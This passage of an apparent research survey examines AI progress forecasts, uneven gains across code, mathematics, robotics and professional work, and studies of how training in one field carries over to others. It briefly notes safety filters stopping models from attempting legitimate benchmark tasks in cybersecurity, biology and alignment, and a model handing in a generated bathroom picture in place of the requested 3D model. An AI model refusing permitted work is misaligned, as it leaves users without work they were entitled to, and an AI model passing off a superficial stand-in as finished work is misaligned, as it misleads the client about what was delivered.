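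The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular panel of AI scientists, economists, company staff and superforecasters. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports on a survey from June and July 2026, in which the median expert predicted that advanced economies would grow by 5% in 2050 if AI progress was rapid, more than double the recent rate. The median expert also gave a one in ten chance of growth of at least 10%. The question covered more countries than the economists' survey, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

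The panel's first results on jobs differed greatly from company executives' predictions. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030 and generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel has underestimated AI's progress in code. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that in late 2025 the median expert predicted a best score on a set of hard programming problems of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The set was small, and a reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five problems, compared with three for all earlier models together. Still, the institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

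A later forecast also looks likely to prove too slow. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey from April and May 2026, the median expert expected AI to reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours on software tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Before the survey had closed, METR estimated that Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% horizon of three hours and six minutes. If horizons double every four months, they would reach eight hours in less than half a year. These errors are good reason to discount the panel's dates for software, but they are weaker evidence against its economic forecasts, which depend much more on what firms do.

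The panel also gave an 80% chance that most of its members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert expected this in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Under the demanding definition used, AGI must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

The table compares the three views with the institute's medians. Lee and the normal-technology camp have made few numerical predictions, so some entries are inferences from their arguments.

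| | By the end of 2028 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| **Progress follows cheap checking** | Software changes a great deal, with no massive disruption in other professions (Lee) | Implied: other work changes first where developers can build realistic practice tasks |
| **AI as a normal technology** | AI may beat experts on most benchmarks that existed in 2025, but the world looks basically the same | AI may still fail at simple errands, and economic change remains gradual |
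| **General progress, fast effects** | AI can perhaps do all white-collar work (35–65% chance before 2028, according to AI Futures) | Unemployment may reach 10–20%, with half of entry-level white-collar jobs gone (Amodei) |
| **Forecasting Research Institute medians, 2026** | AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success (superforecasters) | Experts expect the same software milestone; economists expect growth of 2.5% a year and 61% labour force participation |

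An ordinary growth rate in 2030 would be compatible with either of the first two views. The speed of change in a profession whose work has a good automatic check would distinguish them better. Unemployment above 10% without a recession or other obvious cause would be strong evidence against both.

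## How uneven the measured gains are

Weak links will hold back growth only while AI improves at some kinds of work and not at others. Researchers have good measurements of progress in code and mathematics but much rougher ones for other work, partly because it is harder to score.

### The acceleration in code and mathematics

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) looked for a change of pace in four measures of AI progress: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), METR's 50% time horizon, an index that combines several mathematics benchmarks, and an index of results on WeirdML, a test in which models write code to solve machine learning problems.

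Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. The first is a straight line, which means a constant pace, or a constant doubling time for the time horizon, where Epoch used the logarithm. The second is a line that may bend once. The third has one line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another for all other models. The other five let progress keep speeding up, and the most extreme, a hyperbola, reaches infinity on a definite date.

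Epoch judged the curves by their predictions, because a flexible curve can fit past data and still predict badly. It fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, measured its errors over the following six months, then added the next data point and repeated the test. Across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, the pair of lines did best. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The study is good evidence that progress sped up, but some of the accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so it is weak evidence about whether progress will keep speeding up.

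Epoch cautions that these three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, which AI companies have targeted and where programs can check the answers. AI progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. The study cannot test this because it has no separate measure for work such as law or accounting.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. This is surprising if easy checking drives progress, since WeirdML consists of automatically scored programming tasks. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch suggests that companies have not focused their recent training on such conditions. If so, the gains are uneven even within code. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration.

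### Computer use, driving and robots

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared time horizons on nine benchmarks from different fields. METR combined published scores with estimates of how long each task takes people, and ran almost no new tests. Where only an overall percentage had been published for a benchmark, METR assumed that success falls with task length as it does on its own software tasks. The individual estimates are therefore rough, and newer models have long since surpassed them, but the pattern is still useful.

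Software, competition mathematics and science questions had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, which doubled every two to six months. Horizons for computer use, in which an agent operates ordinary programs or websites, were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. With a doubling time of four months, that puts computer use 21 to 27 months behind, which fits METR's own estimate of about two years.

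Tesla's driving software improved more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months. At that rate it would become eight times better in five years, while a horizon that doubled every four months would grow about 33,000-fold. Driving could therefore improve exponentially, as METR found in every field it examined, and still fall further and further behind code.

METR had few examples of fields with short horizons, so it could not say whether such fields would catch up or stall. One was OSWorld, a test of computer use in which the agent works from screenshots. OSWorld's creators had traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks, a narrow weakness that developers might fix without making the model better at anything else.

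Computer use has improved a great deal since 2025. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement of September 2026, reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a later version of the test, up from 65.7% for the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for Sol. These figures come from the company that sells the model. People completed about 72% of the tasks in the original OSWorld, but the two versions contain different tasks, so this does not show that Astra has matched people.

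Progress in robot control seemed to stall for longer. Playground, a company that sells evaluations of robot software, rates control programs by their odds of beating an older program, π0, where odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. According to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), the best program's rating rose 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026 and then more than ninefold in three months. On tasks that require precision, the odds did not measurably improve during that year and then rose 21-fold.

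Large language models hold the top two places in Playground's ranking, ahead of every program designed specifically for robots. Playground credits much of the acceleration to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, both released in the autumn of 2026. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) also reports close scores for these models, 79 for Astra and 75 for Fable, on a trial test of how well language models understand, plan and act in the physical world.

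On the five robotics benchmarks Playground has followed longest, the best program succeeds at least 80% of the time on 43% of tasks, up from 25% of tasks three months earlier. Playground has a commercial interest in exciting news about robots, but it adds that the programs are still slow and fail most tasks on real robots. Even so, the result weakens Lee's use of robotics as a model for slow progress in office work, because robotics, his example of a hard field, has started to improve quickly.

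### New discoveries

Benchmarks use problems that someone has already solved or at least chosen. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) instead counted new results in the public record to see whether people and AI together were making discoveries faster than before. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

The clearest acceleration was in finding security flaws in software. The table shows the number of flaws disclosed in cURL (a data transfer tool), OpenSSL (an encryption library), the Firefox browser and Microsoft's products.

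| Software | All of 2025 | 2026, up to the date shown | Of those in 2026, credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (5 August) | 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 37 |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 26 |

AI accounts for much of the increase in the first two rows. Little of the increase in the last two is credited to AI, so either people used AI without saying so or they searched harder for other reasons, such as fear of what attackers with AI might find. The additional flaws seem to matter less on average. Of the 15 flaws that AI helped find in cURL, 12 were low severity. VulnCheck, a security company that METR quotes, counted 45% more disclosed flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more that attackers were known to have exploited. That gap may narrow, because attackers can start exploiting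 a flaw months or years after it is disclosed.

The evidence of acceleration was weaker in mathematics. Mathematicians posted 743 combinatorics papers to the main preprint server in July 2026, compared with 377 in January, but the number of papers is a poor measure of their value. METR also checked several established lists of open problems and found three that people had solved or partly solved with AI in 2026, which it considers weak evidence of acceleration. One of the three was the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about polynomials, to which Alpöge and Claude found a counterexample.

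METR tracked seven long-running records in optimisation, the search for faster or more efficient methods, and found no clear acceleration. In one, competitors try to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. AI has contributed five improvements to that record, a fairly small share of the total. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 points a year on the Elo scale of playing strength since 2013, with no change in pace.

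This fits poorly with verifier's law. A training time or a chess rating is an objective score that a computer can easily produce as often as anyone likes, so these problems nearly meet all five of Wei's conditions. If ease of checking were enough, optimisation should have accelerated at least as much as mathematics.

METR offers four possible reasons for the differences between fields:

- People may have spent much more on AI in some fields. Anthropic, for example, pledged up to $100 million in credits to find and fix vulnerabilities.
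- Some problems may be harder for language models, because of the nature of the problem or because developers have trained the models less on it.
- AI companies may keep some discoveries secret, particularly better ways to train AI.
- The data may be too poor in some fields to reveal a real acceleration.

Secrecy could explain why the public record in AI training is flat, but it is a poor explanation for Stockfish's flat record, since an AI company has little reason to hide a better chess program. Data quality does not explain it either, because a third party tests every version of Stockfish against the same opponent on the same machine. The remaining explanations are how much has been spent and how hard the problem is. These would be easier to separate if somebody paid for as many AI attempts to improve Stockfish as companies have paid for to find software flaws.

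This comparison leaves out most of science. As METR points out, other scientists judge the work of most physicists, chemists and biologists qualitatively, and the fields that can track progress with a single number are generally those where results are easy to check.

### Professional work

OpenAI's GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to compare AI with professionals across many occupations. Experienced professionals designed its 1,320 tasks, which cover 44 occupations in nine sectors of the American economy and involve producing documents, spreadsheets, presentations and similar work. According to Epoch AI, an expert in the field ranks the model's work against a professional's without knowing which is which.

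When OpenAI released the test in September 2025, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional on 47.6% of tasks. *GDPVAL* (2025) reports that the best score had reached 70.9% by December. Mercor's *GDPval*, a leaderboard that covers only the 220 public tasks, lists a top score of 79.9%. OpenAI has since moved to a second version with longer assignments. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on this version than GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

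AI does about as well as experts on GDPval's tasks in most of the 44 occupations covered, but those tasks aren't typical of whole jobs because each comes with the context it requires. When GDPval launched, Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* observed that models did best where the prompt gave them everything they needed, and less well in occupations that involve long relationships, reading between the lines or judgement.

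The prompt can give the model a lot of help. In one task, the model has to choose a sample of a bank's figures for an audit. The prompt includes an instruction to look for changes of more than 20% between two quarters, a list of the offices that have had problems in the past, and the names of the two measures that carry more risk. The model only has to apply this information, which an auditor in a real bank might have to find by reading old reports and asking colleagues.

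In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on GDPval and two other tests of office and freelance work to go along with real usefulness. But they say the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could take over a profession.

#### Tests in which the model has to find the context

The research firm SemiAnalysis designed GDPx to remove this help. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) published the first results in *GDPx* on 2 November. The test has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity, biology, software engineering, finance and law. In one finance task, according to the business site Under30CEO, the model works on a simulated takeover of a snack company and must find the facts it needs in about 2,000 files. The usual time limit is eight hours.

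Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) reports that the best model on a new test of AI agents, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12%. It also reports that every model scored zero in law and that only Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance.

These zeros are weaker evidence than they seem that AI's gains are concentrated. The designers wanted tasks that the best models would usually fail, so low scores were partly the aim. Finance and law also use all-or-nothing grading by default. Suppose each legal task has 40 requirements and a model meets each one 90% of the time, independently of the others. It would meet all 40 on only about one task in 70.

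Models also did poorly in the other fields. Every field has equal weight in the total, so Opus 5.5, which scored 12% overall and zero in two fields, averaged just under 15% in the remaining nine, which include software engineering and cybersecurity. Safety filters, which stop some models from attempting tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, lowered that average. On GDPx, AI therefore fails most very hard work in every field and does somewhat worse in finance and law.

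New models quickly raised the best score on GDPx. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reported on 26 November that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 16.4%. The paper also calls Astra bad at software engineering, so its lead must come from other fields.

Earlier tests with scattered information produced similar results. *AA-Briefcase*, from Artificial Analysis, gives models projects that would take people weeks, with the relevant facts spread over thousands of emails, chat messages, transcripts and data files. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Weaker models overlooked whole files, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that emerge only from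 combining several sources.

Law did not always come last. *APEX-Agents* (2026) tested models in January on 480 tasks that professionals estimated would take one to two hours. The best score was 27.3% in investment banking, 25.9% in law and 22.7% in management consulting.

#### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety developed with Scale Labs, tests AI on 240 real freelance projects, including architecture, animation, 3D design, audio, data analysis and web apps. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

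When the index came out in October 2025, the best AI agent scored 2.5%, or six projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8%, or 38 projects, for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. The newer agents also had better equipment. They worked on a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent criticised each piece of work until it approved it or the budget ran out. That budget was $150 per project for Fable and $50 for other models. The increase therefore measures the progress of whole AI systems and exaggerates how much the models alone improved. Customers can use better equipment too, so the progress of whole systems matters more for a question about the economy.

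This score is likely so much lower than GDPval's because many of the projects require an agent to operate graphical software and judge the result by eye or ear. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and had no textures. Missing context cannot explain the gap, since Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes the projects as self-contained and the agent receives the client's brief and files.

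The table sets these tests side by side.

| Test | What the model receives | What counts as success | Best scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | A prompt and files with the necessary context | An expert rates the work at least as good as a professional's | 47.6% (September 2025), 70.9% (December 2025) |
| Remote Labor Index | A client's brief and files | Judges rate the work at least as good as a freelancer's | 2.5% (October 2025), 15.8% (July 2026) |
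| AA-Briefcase | Thousands of scattered files | The work meets every requirement | 3% (June 2026) |
| GDPx | A simulated workplace, with about 2,000 files in finance | Varies by field, with all-or-nothing grading in finance and law | 12.0% (2 November 2026), 19.3% (26 November 2026) |

The tests differ in subject, difficulty and grading as well as in how much context they supply, so the gap between 71% and 3% does not measure the effect of context alone. The errors on AA-Briefcase are better evidence that context matters, because the strongest models failed there mainly at combining scattered facts.

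Epoch AI has also tried models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average against the standards Epoch sets for its employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of the six models tested, including the two in the title, met the employee standard. A single research institute is a small sample, but its staff know what work they would accept from a colleague.

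### How far benchmarks favour checkable work

METR warns that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train models on. It expects nearly every benchmark to be easier for AI than real work in the same field. Researchers may also prefer to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon. If so, a survey of benchmarks would overstate how fast AI improves in general.

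The Center for AI Safety measured one form of this bias when it built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index. The judge opened both pieces of work and decided whether a client would accept the AI's. The researchers adjusted it to match human judgements of earlier models' work and then applied it to two new models.

| Model | Automation rate, human judges | Automation rate, AI judge |
|---|---|---|
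| Earlier models (used to adjust the judge) | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

With the AI judge, the index would have shown a rise of about 15 percentage points, compared with the three to five that human graders found. According to the Center for AI Safety, the judge has the same weakness as the agents it grades, since spotting a fake picture requires opening the 3D file and inspecting it. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order. AI grading may therefore be good enough to identify the best model while badly exaggerating how much work AI can do.

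Several of the newer tests have the opposite bias, because their designers looked for tasks that current models fail. GDPx also deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. SemiAnalysis thinks AI will earn its first trillion dollars in fields that can profit from the strongest models, and chose its subjects accordingly. Averaging such tests with the easier ones would not give a fair estimate for the whole economy.

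Some large occupations hardly appear in benchmarks. METR notes that the nine benchmarks it compared mostly miss the skills needed for management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. GDPval covers only occupations that people do mainly on computers. A nursing benchmark would need patients, or people acting as patients, which would make every attempt slow and expensive.

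### Ways to measure jaggedness

Jaggedness is unevenness relative to people, so measuring it requires a common scale across fields. Epoch AI's separate indices for mathematics and software look suitable. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, by Jaeho Lee, reports scores of 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software for Astra, and 164 overall and 167 in software for Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, 13 months before Astra, so the four points by which Astra's mathematics score exceeds its overall score are worth about three months of general progress.

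The indices compare each model with a typical model, not with people, so a small difference between a model's scores doesn't rule out a large unevenness that all models share. If every model were expert at mathematics and hopeless at cooking, a typical model would score the same in both. The indices can show only how models differ from each other, for example that Astra is more mathematical than Fable.

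Time horizons measure AI against people, but they only work where tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. This is not the case on the Remote Labor Index, where models succeed about as often on long projects as on short ones. They can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, yet they cannot transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly. METR found a similar problem with video, where models answered questions about long recordings almost as accurately as questions about short ones.

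Direct comparison with professionals avoids this difficulty and comes closest to the ordinary meaning of jaggedness, but it relies on judges who often disagree. Experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time on a sample of GDPval tasks, according to Under30CEO. Random disagreement pulls every win rate towards 50%, so AI looks stronger than it is in its weak fields and weaker in its strong ones. If experts disagree more about legal briefs than about computer programs, the comparison will understate AI's lead in code.

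*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), the largest study to use workers' ratings, found that gains were broad. It draws on more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, covering over 6,000 tasks from the American government's list of what each occupation does. The study found little evidence of "crashing waves", or sudden jumps on a narrow set of tasks, and concluded that AI progresses mainly as a "rising tide", improving steadily across many tasks at once.

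This is the best evidence here against strong concentration, but the researchers chose text-based tasks that a language model could plausibly do. Broad gains across those tasks are compatible with slow progress on everything they left out, and also with code being well ahead of the rest.

Some evidence also suggests that models that are better in one field tend to be better in others. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis published indices for finance, law, healthcare, strategy, engineering and economics. Claude Fable 5 led all six, as well as the existing indices for coding and agents, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*. Whatever makes one model better than another seems to help in many fields, although these rankings don't show how close any model is to a human lawyer or doctor.

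### Lags or ceilings

A field where AI is weak might be following the same path as code a year or two later, or it might have reached the limit of current methods. Over the months with available data, most of these fields look more like they are following code. Computer use was about two years behind software in 2025 and has since improved greatly. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in about nine months, and the best score on GDPx rose by more than half in under four weeks.

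Percentage-point gains can understate progress when scores are low. The Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on freelance projects, rose by 13 points between its launch and July 2026, while GDPval rose by 23 points in its first three months. But the odds of success rose about sevenfold on the Remote Labor Index and less than threefold on GDPval. This does not prove that freelance work improved faster, because the periods differ in length and the agents' equipment changed.

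If AI is improving in a field where it is weak, it has not reached its limit there, but the field can still fall further behind code, as driving did in METR's comparison. Researchers would need to measure a field the same way for several years to show that it is catching up, but most tests of professional work are less than 18 months old.

The best candidates for a ceiling are tasks on which newer models do no better than older ones. On 31 of the 91 tasks in AA-Briefcase, no model met even half the requirements in June 2026. In July, models still could not transcribe music or test a game by playing it in real time on the Remote Labor Index. But robots made no measurable progress on precision tasks for a year, and then improved faster on them than on robot tasks in general.

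## Whether skill in code and mathematics carries over to other work

Scores in AI's weaker fields could be rising for two reasons. Training on mathematics and code may also make a model better at work it was never trained on, which is called transfer. Developers may also be using new rewards to train models directly on work that no program can mark right or wrong. Transfer would spread AI's gains at little extra cost, whereas new rewards require money and expert time in each field.

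### From mathematics to conversation

Most comparisons of training methods change both the questions a model practises on and the way its answers are scored at once. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied these separately and kept the training method and the number of questions the same.

They worked mainly with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model with four billion parameters that had so far learned only to predict text. Each version of it practised on 5,000 prompts, 15 times over, from one of three collections or a mixture of them:

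- competition mathematics problems;
- questions with known answers from many subjects, mostly science and engineering;
- chat requests, such as a teacher's request for help with a science project.

For the first two collections, either an automatic check could compare the model's final answer with the known one, or a reward model could score the whole response without seeing a correct answer. A reward model is a language model trained on people's preferences between answers. The chat requests have no correct answer, so only the reward model could score them.

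The table gives the results as percentages. MATH500 is a set of mathematics problems, and HumanEval is a set of short programming tasks. On AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a second language model compares the trained model's responses to open-ended requests with those of an older GPT-4 model, and the score is the trained model's win rate.

| Practice prompts and reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
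|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, answer check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Many subjects, answer check | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

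Training on chat requests improved the model's mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, although only 4.4% of the chat requests were mathematical. Probably the model had already learned mathematics from its original training text rather than from these requests, and almost any sensible reward brought the skill out. Training on 1,000 chat prompts was enough to raise its score on the MATH500 benchmark to 76.4%. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of answers to 20.0%, so the improvement did not come only from neater presentation.

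Transfer in the other direction, from mathematics to chat, was weaker. Versions with nearly the same mathematics scores differed by up to 31 points on AlpacaEval 2, and the one trained on mathematics problems with checked answers scored lowest. More training on checkable questions did not help much. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers had trained on 46 times as many such questions, scored 65.0% on Arena-Hard, about the same as the version trained on 5,000 mathematics problems.

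Training on mathematics raised the model's Arena-Hard score from 26.5% to 64.2%, about 70% of the gain from training on chat. Some of that gain probably came from learning to finish an answer. The original model hit the length limit in 26% of its responses, compared with 3% after the mathematics training.

A second experiment supports this explanation. Yin and colleagues repeated the training on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could already follow instructions. Mathematics practice raised its Arena-Hard score only from 26.0% to 27.2%, while chat practice raised it to 45.9%. AI companies are closer to this second case, because their models can already hold a conversation.

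The models in these experiments had three to eight billion parameters, and each response was limited to 3,072 tokens. Each version made about 61,000 attempts in training, compared with 5.3 million for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Much longer training on much harder problems might teach a large model habits that could be useful in a law firm, such as planning or checking its own work, but these experiments were too small to detect that. The open-ended tests also provide little evidence about professional work, because they consist of single replies judged by another language model.

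### Mathematics practice on larger models

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 publicly available models that were good at mathematics and found that most had not improved at other things. The training method seemed to matter most. Models trained by trial and error kept or improved their other skills more often than models trained to imitate worked solutions.

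Two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base were trained on the same mathematics problems, one by trial and error and the other by imitating long worked solutions. The trial-and-error version improved at programming, science and planning, while the imitation version fell from 69% to 42% on IFEval, a test of whether a model follows precise instructions.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same base model and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT by trial and error on 48,000 problems from the earlier study's collection. The table gives scores in per cent before and after mathematics training.

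| Test | Qwen, Huan and colleagues | Qwen, Cheng and colleagues | Gemma, Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 → 55.7 | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| ToolUse (calling outside tools) | Not tested | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
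| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| HaluEval (recognising false statements) | 35.7 → 40.7 | 35.8 → 29.1 | 61.2 → 60.2 |

Training Qwen and Gemma on the same problems often changed their other skills in opposite directions. Qwen became better at science and planning and worse at using tools, while the reverse happened to Gemma. Even with the same base model, the two studies have conflicting results on whether mathematics training helps or harms instruction-following. Neither result is therefore much help in predicting how training would affect a third model.

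Some apparent transfer also depends on how researchers run the test. Before any practice, the same Qwen model scored 10.7% on ACPBench in one study and 54.3% in the other. Its planning skill was the same in both, so the gap must come from details such as how the researchers posed the questions or read the answers. That makes the first study's 55-point gain look much less impressive.

Smaller experiments suggest that training on mathematics tends to help in other fields, with exceptions. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compared training on mathematics, code, database queries and general questions. Training on mathematics improved results in the other three, while training on database queries made results in mathematics slightly worse. These results are statistical bounds on performance, which are more cautious than ordinary test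 scores. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on mathematics helped with puzzles but often harmed programming.

Training can also improve a seemingly unrelated skill. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), models trained on games improved by 21.8% at algebra, though they remained poor at the games. Training on games, like training on chat, may have brought out skill the models already had.

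How much a model gains from practice in other fields also depends on the field being tested. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that mathematics, code and science gained most from such practice, while logic puzzles, simulation and tables gained little. It attributes the difference to how much of each field appeared in the text the model was first trained on. Within mathematics and code, scores also rose less on harder tests than on easier ones. If the pattern across fields holds generally, transfer will help least with work that people seldom write down, which is also where developers have the fewest examples to train on.

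### How practice can help one task and harm another

Cheng and colleagues suggest that the results are mixed because practice mostly changes which strategies a model chooses. They had Qwen attempt 240 questions 16 times each, both before and after mathematics practice. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. In 12.7% of its attempts, the trained model used a strategy that the original model had not used in any of its 16 attempts at that question, though the original might have used some of these strategies if given more attempts.

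They then worked out how a preference learned on one task spreads to another, using a simplified mathematical model of training. With a single training task, the rule is

new probability of a strategy ∝ old probability × gᶜ,

where g is the factor by which training changed that strategy's probability on the training task. The exponent c measures how much the new task resembles the training task in the model's internal representation.

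Suppose a model at first works out half its answers itself and calls an outside tool for the other half. Practice in mathematics rewards working answers out, so on mathematics problems the model comes to do that 90% of the time and uses the tool 10% of the time. This makes g 1.8 for working answers out and 0.2 for using the tool. On a new task with c = 0.5, the weights are 0.5 × √1.8 = 0.67 and 0.5 × √0.2 = 0.22, so the model now works out the answer itself 75% of the time. It will do better than before if the new task needs calculation and worse if it needs the tool.

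The same process can make a model more reliable while reducing the range of problems it can solve. With one attempt at each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, the trained Qwen model solved about 33% and the original solved 16%. With 1,024 attempts at each problem, the trained model solved 25 and the original solved 27. But on BoxNet, a task the original model rarely managed, training raised the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

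This account fits well with the chat experiment, in which very different kinds of practice produced almost the same gain in mathematics. Practice builds on what a model can already do occasionally, so transfer to nursing or negotiation would depend on how much useful skill the model had absorbed from text. But the formula assumes a fixed set of strategies, so it cannot rule out that longer training creates new ones.

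### Using the model's own probabilities as a reward

If skill in code and mathematics doesn't transfer reliably, developers need rewards for other kinds of work. A small extension of the usual method is to reward correct answers that a program cannot check by matching them word for word. For example, a rule that looks for "the ice absorbs heat from the air" may reject "heat flows from the air into the ice", although both are correct.

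Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, avoid this problem by asking how likely the model thinks the reference answer is after its own reasoning. Each training question needs a reference answer, and the method works as follows:

1. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer.
2. The software removes that answer and puts the reference answer in its place.
3. The same model reads the combined text and assigns a probability to each token of the reference answer. The average of these probabilities is the raw score, r.
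4. The software computes a second score, r′, in the same way but without the reasoning. This shows how easy the reference answer was to guess from the question alone.
5. The reward is r − r′, or zero if the difference is negative.

If the reference answer has an average probability of 0.80 after the reasoning and 0.55 without it, the reward is 0.25. As in DAPO, the software also discards questions on which all the model's attempts earn similar rewards.

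Averaging the token probabilities makes the score less sensitive to a single unexpected word. Suppose the tokens of a three-token answer have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, and a small change raises the first to 0.05. The average rises from 0.54 to 0.55. If the software instead multiplied the probabilities and took the cube root, the score would rise from 0.18 to 0.32.

Yu and colleagues used a new reward to train Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 questions from subjects other than mathematics. Its average on four general reasoning tests rose from 44.9% to 56.1%. Training with an ordinary rule-based check raised it to 54.7%, so most of the gain came from practising on such questions, and the new reward added 1.4 points. The new reward added more for a Llama model, which scored 48.5% with it and 44.4% with the rule-based check. The Qwen model also improved from 63.0% to 78.0% on MATH-500 without practising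 any mathematics questions, another case in which training on other work brought out skill at mathematics.

The method is limited because someone has to write a reference answer for each question, and a good response has to resemble it. Two lawyers can write equally persuasive briefs that have almost no sentences in common. If the first brief is the reference answer, a model whose reasoning led it to the second would assign the first a lower probability and earn a low reward. The study's tests all have definite answers, so the results extend training to more subjects but not to open-ended work.

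### Marking against a rubric

A rubric is a list of requirements that an expert writes for a task. A program or a language model checks a response against each requirement, rather than against one correct answer. The reward can be the share of requirements the response meets, with more weight on the important ones, and training uses it like any other score.

Ball (2025) argues in *CAPE* that most work that seems subjective becomes checkable once someone specifies the context. "Good customer service" is vague, but a particular company might want its staff to acknowledge the problem before offering a solution, offer to involve a manager if the customer is frustrated, check dates before promising them, and ask at the end whether the customer is satisfied.

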